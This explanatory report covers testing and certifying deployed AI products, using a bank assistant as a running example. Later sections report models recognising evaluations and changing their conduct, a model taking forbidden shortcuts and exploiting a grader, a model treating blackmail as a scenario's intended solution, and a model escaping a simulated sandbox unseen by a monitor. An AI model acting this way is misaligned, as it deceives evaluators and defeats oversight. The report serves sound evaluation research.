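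Ownership of the tool is a separate problem. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move on 8 May. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the UK institute's red team, according to its *Inspect Petri*.

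The transfer means that Anthropic no longer controls changes to Petri, but the company still has a head start. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it has had plenty of time to fix the problems Petri finds. New seed instructions that no developer has seen would help show whether those fixes work beyond Petri's own scenarios.

An independent evaluator can also depend on a developer's model. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, yet their expert-guided judge ran on Claude Code. Experts outside Anthropic wrote the standards, but Anthropic can change or withdraw the model that applies them. Slater and colleagues avoided this by using three judges with downloadable weights, which an evaluator can keep unchanged for years. Those judges agreed only moderately with one another (α between 0.63 and 0.75).

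## How many test runs are enough, and which products should get them?

About 3,000 test runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a product fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Evaluators could probably afford that many runs for every chatbot, but they can't afford to have experts examine every product, so someone has to choose which ones the experts examine. Short adaptive tests, risk ratings and random inspection can all help with that choice, but each misses some kinds of harm.

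### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank's assistant has a fixed chance, p, of revealing another customer's balance in any conversation. The chance of n conversations in a row without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no leaks can rule out any value of p that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

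By this "rule of three", 300 clean runs support a claim of "under 1 in 100", 3,000 support "under 1 in 1,000", and 30,000 support "under 1 in 10,000". With one leak in 3,000 runs, the evaluator could claim only "under about 1 in 630". Claiming "under 1 in 1,000" with 99% confidence instead of 95% would take about 4,600 clean runs.

Even a leak rate just under 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, that rate allows nearly 100 leaks a month. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about GPT-5.2 Thinking, which avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks but would still commit more than 500 per million queries at that rate.

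The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tenth of the bank's customers mix Thai and English, and the evaluator tests only in English. The assistant could fail all of those customers, a failure rate of 10%, and still pass all 3,000 runs. The evaluator also needs more runs if the judge misses some leaks. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the evaluator needs 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000.

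Failures often cluster on particular inputs, which makes an unrepresentative test more misleading. Kim and colleagues gave three small models school maths problems built from templates with varying names and numbers. In one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came when the number of cups of water was 1, apparently because the model made an unnecessary unit conversion. A test without that value would have missed most of the errors.

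An evaluator can also use this clustering to save runs. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million randomly chosen runs. Kim and colleagues instead started with random inputs, then drew inputs similar to the failures more often over ten rounds. They corrected for the extra draws by giving those failures less weight. If an input was drawn ten times as often as it would be at random, each failure on it counted as a tenth of a failure.

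For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this gave the same precision with 1/156 of the runs. Elsewhere, it cut the number of runs by a factor of about 17 at most. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and nobody has shown that it works as well on open-ended conversations. Still, the bank's evaluator could try varying the account type, the language and the customer's story in the same way.

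### The cost of testing every product

Testing 100,000 products with 3,000 runs each would take 300 million runs. Suppose a chat run costs one cent, including the automated judge, and an agent run costs a dollar because the agent uses tools and takes many steps. A long agent task could cost far more.

| Type of test | Assumed cost per run | One product | 100,000 products | Four versions of each per year |
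|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | $0.01 | $30 | $3 million | $12 million |
| Agent | $1 | $3,000 | $300 million | $1.2 billion |

Supporting a claim of "under 1 in 10,000" would cost ten times as much. Even so, most of these totals are small compared with the labour cost of full engagements for every version, which would be $17 billion or more a year.

People would still have to check the failures the judge flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, there would be about 30 false alarms per product, or 3 million across 100,000 products. At three minutes each, checking them would take 150,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 85 people. That many people would be a large share of today's specialist workforce, but checking failures takes less expertise than designing a test.

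Evaluators therefore want to run fewer test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which items an evaluator on a tight budget should run first. Researchers have made more progress on choosing items than on showing that the shorter tests can be trusted.

### How adaptive testing chooses questions

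Adaptive testing began with exams for people. A candidate who answers a hard question correctly gets a harder one next, because an easy question would reveal little. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to language models through item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions it gets right as well as how many. The two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct or safe answer as:

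**P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Evaluators estimate a and b from the answers of many earlier models, then choose the question that will tell them most about the new one. They measure this with the question's information:

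**Information = a²P(1 − P)**

Suppose an evaluator has three requests for help with fraud and starts by assuming that θ = 0, the average for earlier models.

| Request | a | b | Chance of a safe answer at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.75 | Information at θ = −0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.5 | −1 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Part of a story | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
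| Disguised as staff training | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.79 | Already asked | Already asked |

The evaluator sends the disguised request first because it separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than the story does, even though the story is closer to the model's estimated ability. If the model answers safely, its estimated ability rises to about 0.75 and the story becomes the best next question. If it answers unsafely, the estimate falls to about −0.32 and the blunt request is the best next question.

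The evaluator can stop once the estimate is precise enough. The estimate's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so reaching 0.3 would take about 14 questions as informative as the disguised request, or about 44 as informative as the story.

### How well short tests work

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used item response theory to shrink several popular benchmarks to a small fraction of their size. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how large the performance gap between two models had to be for such a short test to rank them reliably. With 10 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the gap had to be 12.5 percentage points when tinyBenchmarks selected the questions and 20 when they were selected at random. With 500 questions, it had to be 2 points either way, so careful selection no longer helped.

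Safety benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive testing on six of them and measured how closely the resulting rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
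|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six questions instead of 5,694 cuts the number of runs by 99.9%, but random questions did slightly better than adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. An evaluator should therefore compare any adaptive test with a random one before adopting the more complex method.

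*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, used a larger sample of 192 models and eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten chosen at random, a saving of 97–99% over running the full benchmark. With 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

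The researchers also found that the benchmarks measured at least three different things: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each estimated all three. At one cent a run, giving those 75 questions to 100,000 products would cost $75,000. The tests are a plausible first screen, but the researchers calibrated them on base models, so an evaluator would have to check that the questions also work on products.

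That calibration is a problem for product testing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates of difficulty and discrimination are much less precise when they come from tens or hundreds of models than from the large samples used for human exams. A firm that tests ten banks' assistants has only ten sets of answers, so near-random selection may suit it better. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that a near-random method had its greatest advantage when data from only a few earlier models were available, and that it kept up with more elaborate methods when data from thousands were available.

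Questions may also need recalibrating for each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that a question's discrimination, or how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, depends heavily on the language. Swahili was the clearest outlier, and choosing questions by difficulty alone was safer. Old results also can't replace new tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newer models from those of older ones, and found that a few results from the new model helped more than data from additional old models.

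Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and concluded that no single degree of shortening is safe for every benchmark. They add that adaptive tests take longer because each question has to wait for the previous answer, and that their results are harder to compare because each model gets different questions. Stopping early saves a lot of testing when a product is clearly good or bad, but a close case may need almost the whole benchmark. The evaluator also needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. Otherwise, someone who checks the score after every answer will eventually see a lucky streak and stop there.

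### Why a short test can miss rare harms

Questions that every model answers the same way don't help rank models, so both safety studies discarded them. But a new product could be the first to fail one of these questions, perhaps because its documents contain something dangerous that the earlier models were never given.

Adaptive selection also avoids questions that nearly every model gets right. An average model gives a safe answer 99.75% of the time to a question with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of −4. The question's information is therefore only about 0.006, less than a hundredth of the disguised request's, so the evaluator would almost never ask it. But if the question tests whether the assistant will read out another customer's balance, the bank cares a great deal about the 0.25% of answers that are unsafe.

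An ability score also differs from a failure rate. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability scores if they fail on different questions. Spagliardi and colleagues compare safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, which look similar although the first model fails 43 times as often. Item response theory ranks such models but doesn't measure how often either will harm a customer.

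After ten answers with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, however well the evaluator chose the questions. Short tests are therefore useful for comparing base models or deciding which products to examine next. For a harm the bank can't tolerate, the evaluator needs thousands of runs, a targeted search for failures, or a safeguard outside the model that makes the failure impossible.

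### Cheap tests first, deep tests second

One way to ration experts is to extend the UK institute's tiers from base models to products, so that every product gets a basic test and only a worrying result leads to a deep one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs "scalable" evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, with periodic deeper tests that check whether the scalable ones work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the scalable evaluations as automated and the deeper tests as led by experts. This arrangement dates from April 2025 and may change. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

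The number of referrals depends on how accurate the cheap test is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 products have a serious fault, and the cheap test flags 90% of the faulty products and 10% of the sound ones. These rates are plausible for a good screen, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar ones when they looked for models told to behave unusually cautiously on certain test questions. But they caught only 35% of models that behaved cautiously throughout, so the table also includes that rate. The rates for the stricter cutoff are a guess.

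| Cheap test | Faulty products referred | Faulty products missed | Sound products referred | Deep tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of faulty and 10% of sound products | 900 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Flags 35% of faulty and 10% of sound products | 350 | 650 | 9,900 | 10,250 |
| Stricter cutoff: flags 60% of faulty and 1% of sound products | 600 | 400 | 990 | 1,590 |
| Two 90%/10% tests in a row, with independent errors | 810 | 190 | 990 | 1,800 |

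Even the good screen sends the experts eleven sound products for every faulty one. That makes 10,800 products in all, far more than present staff could test. They could do between 2,640 and 5,280 tests a year, if each took as long as was common in Singapore's pilot. A stricter cutoff would bring the number down to what they could handle, but it would miss 400 faulty products. Adding a second cheap test looks much better, provided the two tests make different mistakes, which they probably won't if they share a judge or a set of questions.

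All these figures are for one version of each product. With four versions a year, even two cheap tests in a row would lead to 7,200 deep tests a year. Buyers should also treat a pass on the cheap test as weaker assurance than a pass on the deep one.

OpenAI's idea of using deep tests to check the cheap ones matters because an evaluator who examines only flagged products never learns how many faults the screen misses. Deep tests on a random sample of the products that passed would help, but slowly. Of the 89,200 products that pass the good screen, only 100 are faulty, so 300 deep tests would be more likely than not to find none. It would be quicker to plant known faults, as Bloom's developers did, and count how many the screen catches. For example, a bank could supply a copy of its assistant with the privacy filter switched off.

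### When random inspection deters

A small chance of a deep test can improve products that nobody tests, if the company has enough to lose. Suppose a company can save money by skipping its own safety work. A company that cares only about the expected cost will do the work if:

**Penalty > money saved ÷ (chance of a deep test × chance that the test finds the fault)**

If skipping the work saves $50,000 and a deep test finds the fault 80% of the time, the penalty has to be large.

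| Deep tests per year among 100,000 products | Chance of a deep test | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | 0.275% | about $23 million |
| 2,640 | 2.64% | about $2.4 million |
| 5,280 | 5.28% | about $1.2 million |

A large bank could pay any of these fines, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. A start-up with only $500,000 to lose would ignore a $2.4 million penalty, since it could go bankrupt instead of paying in full. Deterring it would take a 12.5% chance of a deep test. Losing access to an app store or a large customer might work better than a fine, because the threat is credible even against a small company.

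Deterrence also requires someone who can choose which products to test without the company's consent and penalize the company for what the tests find. Voluntary evaluation provides neither power. Penalties don't directly prevent honest mistakes, but they give companies a reason to look for them.

Inspectors can make the threat much stronger by choosing products from a smaller group. If they used all 2,640 tests on 5,000 products that can move money, give medical advice or do something equally serious, each product would have a 53% chance of a deep test, and a penalty of about $118,000 would be enough. The companies behind the other 95,000 products would then face no threat of a deep test.

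### By risk, by reach or at random

Inspectors could choose the riskiest products, the most widely used ones or a random sample. To compare these choices, suppose that 400 of the 1,000 faulty products are among the 5,000 high-risk ones. Suppose also that the 2,640 most popular products have 80% of all users but an average fault rate, and that a deep test again finds 80% of faults.

| How inspectors choose 2,640 products | Serious faults found | Share of users covered | Main weakness |
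|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | about 169 | about 2.6% | Misses products wrongly rated as low-risk |
| By reach | about 21 | 80% | Misses little-used products that could do great harm |
| At random | about 21 | about 2.6% | Spends most tests on fairly harmless products |

Selecting products by risk finds eight times as many faults here, but only because the example assumes that the ratings are informative. No one seems to have good figures for how often real AI products have serious faults. Companies would also have a reason to describe their products as harmless, and the bank could do so by not mentioning its card-freezing tool.

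The same fault does more damage in a product with a million users than in one with a hundred, so a sensible ranking would multiply the chance of a fault by the harm to each person and the number of people affected. The bank's assistant might then rank above both a popular email-drafting tool and a riskier product that few people use.

Inspectors should still choose some products at random, to keep every company at some risk of a deep test and to check the ratings. If they used 500 of the 2,640 tests this way and the rest on high-risk products, they would find about 141 faults instead of 169, but they could estimate how common serious faults are across the whole market. By the rule of three, if the tests found no serious fault in the 500 random products, fewer than about 0.6% of all products would have one that the deep test can reliably find. If the low-risk products in the sample were faulty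 as often as the high-risk ones, the inspectors would know that their ratings were not working.

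## Does a passed test still describe the product people use?

A passed test describes what the evaluator saw that day. The product people use may differ because the company prepared for the test or because the product has changed since. Hidden questions and checks that the tested model is the one on sale catch much of the preparation at low cost, but they don't help when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Change after testing is easier to handle, because evaluators can set conditions under which a result lapses.

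### Practice, selection and substitution

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few large companies had advantages that distorted the ranking.

One advantage was that a company could collect the prompts from its model's contests and use them for practice. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures containing between 0% and 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same source, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Some of that may be real improvement at answering everyday questions, but a buyer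 who saw only the scores would probably expect the 70% version to be much better at everything.

Some companies could also enter many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will, by chance, be about 20 points too high on average. A company could similarly take a faulty product to several evaluators and report only a pass. A product with a 10% chance of passing any one evaluator's test has a 52% chance of passing at least one of seven.

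Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions can be tested privately, for instance to three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had asked its organisers why its models appeared so rarely, but their proposal still makes sense. Product evaluators could similarly list each engagement in a public register before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

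The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use. Singh and colleagues cite press reports about Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on this point. Such mismatches also occur outside leaderboards. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. The hosts may have had ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to save money, but a safety result for Meta's weights might not hold for those eleven services.

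### How long a hidden question stays hidden

The usual defence against developers practising for a test is a hidden test set, like those used by AILuminate and Gray Swan's tracker. Its main weakness is that the evaluator has to send the questions to the model, and when the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every prompt.

Using a different sample of hidden questions for each test slows their exposure. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 hidden questions about banking and draws 100 at random for each test. After two years of quarterly tests, one bank's assistant will have received about 57% of the questions. The base model's developer receives them much faster. If fifty banks build on the same model and each takes one test, the developer's servers will have received more than 99% of the questions after a single round.

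If an expert needs an hour to write and check each new question, at $100 an hour, the full set of 1,000 costs $100,000. Fifty banks could share that for $2,000 each, but sharing also uses up the questions quickly. Replacing the whole set every quarter would cost each bank $8,000 a year, which a bank can easily afford but a small start-up may not. A contract could forbid the developer to keep test prompts or train on them, but the evaluator would have little way to check.

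Changing the names and amounts in old questions is an easy way to detect a model that has memorised answers word for word, but the ArenaHard result suggests it won't detect one that has been trained on the same kinds of question.

Evaluators can also test for leaks directly by comparing scores on old and new questions. Suppose an assistant gets 92% on 500 old questions and 80% on 100 new ones. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder. To rule that out, the evaluator could give both sets to a model that nobody could have trained on the old questions, such as one that predates them.

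### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

To compare two interfaces, Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to both and collect several answers from each. Language models vary their wording, so two answers to a prompt may differ even when they come from the same model. The test therefore looks at whether answers from different interfaces differ more than answers from the same one:

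**Difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B**

If the three averages are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, the difference is 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. For identical models it should be close to zero. The evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times to see how large a difference chance would produce, and flag a change if the real difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

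With about ten answers per prompt, this method caught the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Four independent checks would all miss it about once in 400 times. The method needs only sample answers for comparison, so an evaluator can use it on a closed model by saving some answers during the original test. The bank's evaluator should query the base model directly, because an ordinary update to the bank's documents would also change the assistant's answers.

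A dishonest host could send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that detects this when 10% of requests are switched. It looks for an excess of answers that the genuine model would be unlikely to give, after allowing for innocent differences in how hosts run a model. The test needs a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of computing to score the answers. False alarms stayed within the test's limit for all 26 honest services the researchers tried.

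All these methods can fail if the host recognises the check. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is hard to notice, but concedes that a host who knew the method might send the revealing prompts to the genuine model. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with downloadable weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of check against hosts that compressed the model, mixed in a substitute or evaded benchmarks. They suggest that secure hardware would give a more certain answer. A protected part of the chip would sign a statement of which model it was running, so the customer wouldn't have to infer it from the model's answers. But hosts would have to adopt the hardware and accept slower performance.

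The statistical checks are cheap enough to run on every product. A check that collects ten answers to each of 25 prompts, at one cent per answer, costs $2.50. Running it weekly on 100,000 products would cost $13 million a year. False alarms would be the larger burden, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 52,000 a year. Repeating the check after each alarm, before anyone investigates, would remove most of them.

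### When the model recognises the test

Even if the bank sells exactly the model that the evaluator tested, the model may behave differently in the test if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may mention its suspicion in its written reasoning, or the suspicion may show only in its internal activity. In 96% of runs in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what its developer intends. That figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December.

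A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. To look for a stronger effect, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits and counted the transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

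Recognising a test seems to make models behave better in some cases and worse in others, so a product can look either safer or more dangerous in testing than it is. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that someone might be evaluating it. In 2026, a Google DeepMind team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse after recognising an artificial scenario, because it took the scenario for a puzzle in which blackmail was the intended solution.

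In one informal experiment, telling a model that it was being tested sharply reduced its cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a fall from 34% to 7% is hard to dismiss as noise. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on peralice's own benchmark of such temptations, but it exploited the grader on a less obvious coding task.

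#### Who seems to be asking

Models also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, and their colleagues reported an experiment on this in *user awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan et al.). They sent two Claude Sonnet models the same questions under 280 user identities, split equally among well-known AI figures, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared only in background details such as an email address.

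The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Some individuals had much larger effects. On borderline requests, Claude was 7.3 points less likely than usual to be suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender.

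In a smaller comparison, 22 of 24 models from six families were less confident when Askell appeared to be the user. Newer models seldom mention that they have recognised someone. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its written reasoning, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing clearly harmful in this, but they point out that many evaluations use made-up names and companies. An evaluator who logs in to the bank's assistant as "Test Customer 1", or with a well-known testing organisation's email address, may get different answers from those a real customer would get.

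#### The effect on cheap, repeated tests

The cheapest tests are the easiest for a model to recognise, because they use obviously invented customers to ask thousands of products similar questions. Running more of these tests doesn't help. If a model never fails when it recognises a test, an evaluator who sees 3,000 clean runs can apply the rule of three only to the runs that the model did not recognise as tests.

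| Share of runs the model recognises as a test | Clean runs that count | Claim they support for real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | Under 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 300 | Under 1 in 100 |
| 96% | 120 | Under 1 in 40 |

This is close to the worst case, since a model that suspects a test won't always behave perfectly. The problem also matters less for some questions. Suspecting a test gives a model little reason to quote a different overdraft fee, though it may answer more carefully. The problem matters much more for tests of whether the assistant will bend a rule under pressure.

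Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by using realistic material from actual products, an approach that Kissane and colleagues found helps. The bank, for example, could supply old customer conversations with the personal details replaced. Evaluators can also measure recognition alongside behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI lab, and separately examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. A product evaluator could report both results, so that buyers would give less weight to a good score if the model recognised the test.

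The alternative is to examine real use. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators have to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". This looks promising because *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports unspoken signs of suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in under 1% of normal conversations. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right that the bank can't wait until a customer loses money to learn that its assistant freezes the wrong card. The bank probably needs both tests before release, for harms it can't tolerate, and samples of real conversations afterwards, to check that the tests predicted how the assistant behaves.

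### Results that expire

A product can also change after an honest test. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the bank, a finding might read:

> In June, the assistant did not reveal another customer's balance in any of 3,000 test conversations in English and Thai. This result applies to version 3.2 with its current base model, filter and three tools. It expires after twelve months, or sooner if any of these change.

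Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier developers combines periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after major events such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks of whatever changes quickly. The same idea can work for a single product if each trigger cancels only the results it affects. The triggers below are one possible set for the bank's assistant, with thresholds that are guesses the bank would need to adjust with experience.

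| Retest trigger | Results that lapse | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New base-model version, new host or further training | All | Full retest before customers get the change |
| New tool, or wider powers for an old one | Card freezing and privacy | Retest of both before launch |
| New instructions or filter settings | Refusals, investment advice and privacy | Automated retest within a day |
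| New fee list | Answers about the changed fees | Automated questions with the new answers, the same day |
| New language or group of customers | None, but the old results don't cover it | Tests with typical questions from those customers |
| Two same-model alarms in a row | All, until someone explains the alarms | Questions to the host, then a retest if necessary |
| One confirmed leak of a customer's data | Privacy | The bank turns off balance look-ups until it has fixed and retested them |
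| Five similar complaints in a month | Whatever the complaints concern | An evaluator reads the conversations |
| Twelve months since the last full test | All | Full retest with new questions |

Some schemes are stricter about how often products must be retested. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, calls for quarterly retests. A fixed interval is easy to enforce, but products can change at any time between tests. A bank might replace its product's base model the day after a test, and for nearly three months the latest result would describe the old version.

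Most of the triggers can run automatically. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the assistant's instructions, tool list and filter settings. Changing even one character changes the hash, and the system then marks the affected results as lapsed. A hash covers only files that the bank holds, so detecting changes at the developer or host requires the weekly same-model check. For that check to run independently, the bank would have to let the evaluator's software read the hashes and query the model without asking permission first.

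Most product tests in Singapore's pilot took two to four weeks. If the bank made four major changes a year and ordered a full test after each one, its assistant would spend 8 to 16 weeks a year without a valid result. Testing each change before it goes live avoids that gap but delays improvements. For small changes, an automated retest of a few hundred prompts can finish within a day, and an expert only has to review the failures.

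Strict triggers can do harm if they discourage companies from fixing faults. Suppose the bank discovers a way to trick its assistant and could block it by adding one line to the instructions. If that line suspended the assistant's certificate until an evaluator was free, the bank might delay the fix. A sensible rule would let urgent fixes take effect at once and allow a short period for the retest, but still require a test before the assistant gains any new power.

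Continuous checks can also include a second AI model that watches what the product does and raises an alarm. This is useful for simple faults, but recent models are harder to monitor this way. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested the model without its usual safeguards. A bank's assistant has access to far less. Still, the bank shouldn't rely on a monitor alone where a fixed rule would do, such as one that stops the assistant from freezing any card that isn't the customer's own.

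### What people find after release

Customers will use the assistant in ways no evaluator thought of, and some will notice faults. Their reports help only if they reach someone who can act on them. Longpre said in April 2025 that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to tell nobody, email one company or post about it on social media.

*FLARE-AI* compared 12 existing ways to report AI problems, including developers' own forms and public databases. They differed widely in what they accepted and what they asked for, with 7 fields on one form and 53 on another. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most recorded just the model's name, but developers told the researchers that they also need the version, how the user reached it and the user's location. These details are especially important for products, because the same model may behave well on its developer's website and badly inside a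 bank's assistant.

The researchers built a common form to address this, also called FLARE-AI. It begins with a few questions about the type of problem and then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are required. The reporter can send the finished report to several developers, security organisations and databases at once, or download it without sending it. The team designed the form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these experts would have to process the reports, which makes the design credible, but the consultation doesn't show that many people will use the form or that companies will fix faults faster.

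Sending one report to several places matters because the person who notices a fault often can't tell who caused it. If the assistant reads out a stranger's balance, the bank may have set up its account search badly, or the base model may have failed to follow a correct instruction. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini raised the same difficulty at an October 2024 workshop described by CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. A flaw in a model that companies reach through an API affects the developer and every business that builds on it, and nobody has settled whom the finder should tell.

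Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect events that have already caused harm. They can reveal patterns too rare for any one company to notice. Suppose an assistant freezes the wrong card once in 10,000 conversations, and one affected customer in twenty reports it. A bank with 100,000 conversations a month would get one report every two months and might assume the customer had made a mistake. Fifty such banks using the same base model would together get about 25 reports a month. If the reports named the model and its version, someone would soon suspect a shared cause.

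Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar system for California, modelled on the adverse-event reports that other industries collect. They suggest that existing regulators could often deal with the problems it uncovers without new powers. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people used the product without trouble or noticed a fault and didn't report it. Some harms also go unreported because the victim can't see them. A customer can tell that her card has stopped working, but not that the assistant gives worse advice to people with foreign names. To find that, a tester has to ask the same question under many names.

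### Protecting the people who test

Outside researchers who look for faults take a legal risk, since they may have to break a product's terms of use to show that its safeguards fail. The company could close their accounts or sue them. Longpre contrasts this with ordinary software security, where many companies promise not to take action against honest researchers and pay them for what they find. Google paid $12 million in one year. When he spoke, similar protection for other AI flaws was largely missing, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started to offer some rewards.

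The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support one for third-party evaluators because it could bring out more information than companies choose to disclose. Speakers at the Princeton workshop wanted technical as well as legal protection. The technical protection would have to include a way to stop providers from automatically blocking testers' accounts, since a genuine test of a safeguard can look just like an attack.

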